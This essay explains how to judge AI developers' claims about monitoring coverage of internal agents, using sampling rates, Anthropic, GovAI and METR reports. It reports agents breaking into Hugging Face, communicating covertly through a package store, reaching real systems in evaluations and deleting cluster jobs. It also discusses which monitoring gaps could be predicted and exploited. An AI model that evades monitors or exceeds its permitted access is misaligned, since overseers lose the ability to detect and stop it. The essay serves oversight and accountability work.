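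Counts are less useful for rare events. A customer of Copilot Studio may go weeks without changing how users sign in to an agent, so zero entries can be correct. The firm then has to produce the event itself. It can schedule a harmless change to a test agent every week and raise an alarm if no entry arrives within a day. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends a similar probe for monitors, in which staff regularly submit material that the monitor should flag. The probe must enter through the same channel as ordinary traffic. Anthropic's classifier might have flagged a probe sent directly to it every week while the contractor platforms remained unprotected.

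### Alerts and systems without a clear owner

Some gaps persist because each group believes another is responsible. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a filter that should have kept certain published conversations out of Claude's training data but let them through over several model generations. One reason was that teams had conflicting assumptions about who was responsible for which part. At OpenAI, some people knew about the message board, but the leaders who would have had to judge what it meant did not.

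The inventory already gives each agent and channel an owner. For each kind of alert, the insurer should also decide in advance who receives it, who can stop the agent and who else must know. It also needs a default for when nobody can decide. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, so it suits alerts about a breached security boundary better than alerts about an unusual number of database reads.

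Alerts should also stay linked to related alerts and observations after someone closes them. The observation in late May and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July all involved the same package store, and each had an explanation that seemed sufficient at the time. If the ticket for the 5 July alert had listed the two earlier events, the people deciding whether to resume the evaluations on 7 July would have known that agents had been using the store to communicate for weeks.

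## Judging what AI developers report about their own coverage

Customers and regulators usually can't run these tests on a developer's logs. They have to rely on what the developer publishes about its own agents, and that may be little more than a percentage.

### How a percentage depends on its denominator

Suppose a developer runs 1,000,000 agent sessions in a month and its monitor misses 1,000 of them. The developer can truthfully report that it monitored 99.9% of its sessions. But only 1,000 of the sessions had production credentials, which give an agent access to the live systems customers use, and the monitor missed 200 of those.

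| Sessions | Total | Unmonitored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With production credentials | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| Without them | 999,000 | 800 | 99.92% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

A session with production credentials was about 250 times as likely to go unmonitored as one without. This can happen without anyone planning it, for example, if the team that maintains the live systems uses an old harness that nobody connected to the monitor, or is exempt because its sessions contain customers' data.

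Reported coverage also depends on whether the developer counts sessions or actions. If the 1,000 missed sessions ran overnight and took 5,000 actions each, while the others took 50, the monitor covered 99.9% of sessions but only 91% of actions. The developer could also raise coverage of production sessions from 80% to 100% by declaring the 200 missed ones out of scope, without the monitor examining any more sessions.

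Five questions expose most of these problems:

1. Share of what? Sessions, actions, tokens and employees can give very different percentages for the same month.
2. Which deployments? The total may leave out training runs, evaluations or contractors' platforms.
3. Logged or examined? A developer may store every session and review very few.
4. Sampled or not? If the monitor reads a sample, the rate may be lowest for the riskiest sessions.
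5. How soon? A review three months later still counts towards coverage, but it comes too late to stop anything.

### Anthropic's figures from February to August 2026

Anthropic has published enough detail to answer some of these questions. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* described offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and shell commands. A fairly small minority had opted out, for example because they used Claude Code with user data that the monitor couldn't yet protect well enough. That is a good reason for an exemption, but an outsider would particularly want sessions with user data to be monitored.

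If every employee used Claude Code equally, these two figures would guarantee only that the supervisor ran on at least 9% of edits and commands. However, each time it ran, it also analysed the other actions in the session. If a session has 40 edits and commands, and the supervisor runs on a random 10% of them and sees everything up to that point, it has a 98.5% chance of running at least once. On average it sees about 31 of the 40 actions, because it misses only those after its last run. The same sampling rate therefore gives a coverage of 10%, 78% or 98.5%, depending on whether the developer counts runs, actions or sessions. Anthropic claimed only that the supervisor covered more than 10% of actions.

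The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts. The same report says that Anthropic did not monitor the use of Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security work on classified cloud services. A reader could not have learned this from the Claude Code figures alone.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave separate rates for different kinds of internal traffic. It describes two monitors. One reads only the model's replies, including its extended thinking (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and the other also reads the prompts.

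| Traffic from most internal users | Monitor that reads replies | Monitor that reads prompts and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Most common agent harnesses | All replies with extended thinking | 25% of exchanges that contain an action |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of replies with extended thinking | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No separate rate | A further 0.02% |

The second monitor also read everything the first one flagged. Despite the 25% rate, it covered the majority of prompts from the most common harnesses, because most transcripts contain many actions.

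The coverage figures for February (10%) and April (25%) aren't comparable, because the first is a share of edits and commands in Claude Code and the second is a share of exchanges across several harnesses. Monitoring probably improved, since the April system also reached traffic outside the common harnesses and, within them, read every reply with extended thinking. But it's impossible to tell whether it covered more people, because the description changed from "more than 90%" of employees to "most" internal users.

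The April document also makes two accurate statements that can sound contradictory. It says that the monitoring covers "the majority of agentic usage", and a few pages later that it covers only "a minority of sandboxed agentic usage", meaning agents in isolated environments. This monitoring did not cover two kinds of sandboxed usage: reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and most evaluations. Anthropic used separate monitors for reinforcement learning.

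Anthropic logged all the reinforcement learning sessions and most of the evaluations, so staff could investigate them later. It could truthfully have said that it logged those evaluations, but not that it had examined them.

A coverage figure would count a session as monitored once the monitor had examined it, even if no person ever saw it. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but later stages of the system did not pass them on to a researcher, probably because those stages focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

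Anthropic published its next Risk Report in mid-August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists its sampling rates, which match those from April, although a newer model ran the second monitor. Roughly half of the tokens from agent harnesses reached that monitor at some point. In April, Anthropic had reported "the majority of prompts", so it is unclear whether the coverage changed or only the unit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the report covers events only up to 15 July, so its figures were a month old on publication.

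According to ai.rud.is, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of clusters with sensitive resources. This gap is the real counterpart of the production sessions in the constructed case, but it is reported without a number, so it could be 1% or 50%.

At a 0.2% rate, the monitor reads about one exchange in 500. If it samples each exchange separately, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange in a session of 100, so most sessions of that length go entirely unread. The cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude reached real systems were in this traffic.

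The overall share of exchanges that a monitor samples depends on the volume of each kind of traffic as well as its sampling rate, so even a full list of rates isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose a monitor samples 25% of exchanges from common harnesses and 0.2% of other traffic. If 80 million out of 100 million exchanges with actions come from the common harnesses, the monitor samples about 20% of the total. If only 20 million do, it samples about 5%. A developer that publishes its rates should therefore publish the volumes too.

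On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". It gave no percentage, and "most other forms" counts kinds of use, so one remaining form could still account for most of the traffic. "Frontier" seems to leave out older and smaller models. "Internal" leaves out evaluations on other organisations' systems, where the incidents that prompted the change took place. For those evaluations, Anthropic now asks partners who test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously and end any run that goes out of scope.

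In the announcement, Anthropic openly acknowledges what its earlier system had missed. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Those reviews did not find the incidents. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar notes that the earliest incident in the company's account happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic found it only through a separate search of past transcripts, which began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That reading is harsh but reasonable, given the 0.2% rate and that another company's disclosure prompted the search.

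### Telling goals from achieved coverage

Companies often describe finished and planned work in the same paragraph, so readers should check the verbs to see which controls are already deployed, since only those count as coverage. By the end of August, Anthropic had deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and some training environments did not yet have an updated classifier that it planned to deploy soon.

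In September, Anthropic also said it was establishing a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. This would make its monitoring coverage easier to follow only if the criteria include monitoring and every report measures coverage in the same units.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion indicates that the company has since widened its monitoring beyond employees' coding agents. But readers can't use the report to calculate what share of research sessions is monitored without knowing how many sessions OpenAI runs and how many the new system examines.

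A goal of monitoring every workload connected to tools would be broader than one limited to coding agents, but it would still depend on who decides which workloads count as connected. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a list based on the intended design might well have left them out. A firm that adopts this goal should build its list from observed network connections and report what share of the listed workloads it monitors.

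Other developers seem to have published much less. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published information about their offline monitoring, as far as GovAI knew. If that is still true, outsiders have no coverage figure to examine for Google DeepMind or Meta. A roadmap from Google DeepMind or any other developer could commit the company to monitoring more agents by a certain date, but readers would still need a later report of how many it monitored.

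A company that publishes no figures may still have monitoring, but a customer has no basis for assuming that the company's coverage resembles Anthropic's.

### What GovAI wants developers to report

Coverage alone doesn't show whether monitoring works. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the companies publish. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the later filters pass them on to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. The employees may have noticed only obvious cases, so this result doesn't show that the monitor catches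 subtle ones.

GovAI's conclusion about Anthropic's reporting still holds, although Anthropic did run one simple test of its later filters in April. Staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filters forwarded four. With only five transcripts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filters for its other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how the changes affected the number of bad transcripts caught.

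GovAI recommends that developers report four numbers:

- The fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- The fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- The fraction of those that the reviewers escalate
- The time between an attack and its detection

It also asks developers to make the synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, since the second and third numbers are otherwise uninformative.

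Multiplying the first three numbers gives a rough estimate of how often an attack would lead to a response. If a developer monitors 80% of outputs, 70% of synthetic attacks reach a person, and reviewers escalate 90% of those, the result is about 50%, though none of the three figures looks alarming by itself. The calculation assumes that attacks are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, so GovAI's request for separate figures by deployment type is very useful. In the constructed case, separate figures would have shown the 80% figure hidden by the overall 99.9%, provided that the developer treated sessions with production credentials as a separate type.

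A developer could still choose session types so broad that they hide where coverage is weak. "Internal use", for example, could combine an assistant that drafts meeting notes with an agent that manages the training clusters. It would be better to group sessions by what the agent can do than by product name. Groups could include sessions where the agent can change live systems, reach the internet or read customer data.

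### METR's access to four developers

An outside assessor can ask for information that companies don't publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. METR needed the companies' approval to publish any non-public information, but not to publish the report as a whole.

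METR mainly examined whether agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could, on a small scale, but that they couldn't have made such an operation highly robust against security measures and monitoring. This implies that METR didn't consider the safeguards at the time complete enough to rule out small cases. The executive summary doesn't give the share of agents monitored at any of the four companies, so readers can't use it to compare the companies' coverage.

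METR openly describes several limits that bear on this:

- Any company could leave the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
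- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The last of these limits matters most for coverage. When a report discusses four companies together, a company with poor monitoring has little to fear from it, and customers learn little about their own provider.

METR is also only partly independent. It states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. It acknowledges that its need for their continued cooperation influenced the design of the pilot. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. This is METR's judgment of its own work, though it may be true, since few outsiders have had comparable access.

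The findings are also getting old. The assessment ended before the release of Mythos Preview and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Whether developers should publish coverage figures

Detailed coverage figures also show where monitoring is thin. Anthropic says it redacted part of its April document for a similar reason. It discloses that its monitoring misses some agent use in ways that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict, but it withholds the specifics to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, the model's guesses did not include the redacted ones, so the redaction may well be useful.

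How much a published coverage figure helps someone avoid monitoring depends on why some exchanges go unexamined. If a monitor reads a random 25% of exchanges, publishing the rate doesn't reveal which ones it will read. If it always skips one platform, naming that platform shows people where they won't be monitored. At a random rate of 0.2%, a short session is almost certain to go unread too. The figures that outsiders most need are therefore often the ones that would most help a malicious reader.

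Redaction gives limited protection, however, because Anthropic made the redacted text available to its technical employees. The redaction mainly keeps the details from outsiders and future models. Staff need to know about a gap to avoid putting sensitive work there, which is a reason to share such details at least that widely.

Publishing specific figures also puts useful pressure on a developer. Because Anthropic had disclosed the 0.2% rate, ai.rud.is could connect it to the cybersecurity incidents and criticise the monitoring specifically. Anthropic announced broader monitoring about two weeks later, although the incidents probably influenced that decision more than the criticism did. Outsiders would have had much less to criticise if Anthropic had published only that it monitored "the majority" of agent use.

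Developers should publish the share of agent actions they monitor in each broad type of deployment, along with the volume of each type and the usual delay before review. They can withhold the list of permanent exemptions until they have closed them. If even a broad figure would point to one weak system, the developer could publish a range, or wait to publish the exact figure until after the repair. A developer that waits needs a deadline, because it could otherwise keep the figure secret for years on the grounds that the repair isn't finished.

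An independent assessor could examine the details that the public doesn't see, and there are some precedents for this. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's offline monitoring from the inside. For a different part of the February report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a non-public supplement that included an internal review and some results of internal monitoring. In April, Anthropic said it would show its redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

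These arrangements still depend on the developer's willingness to take part. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but did not. An assessment would be more useful to outsiders if the developer couldn't withdraw silently and the assessor could state publicly, for each company, whether the published coverage figures were accurate. The assessor wouldn't have to reveal which sessions the monitor missed.

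The assessor should also check the denominator, since a developer can calculate a percentage correctly from an incomplete list. Anthropic's February report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so an assessor who worked only from that report would have had no reason to ask about them. Starting from the total number of sessions on the company's model servers would have required the assessor to find out where the unaccounted-for sessions came from.
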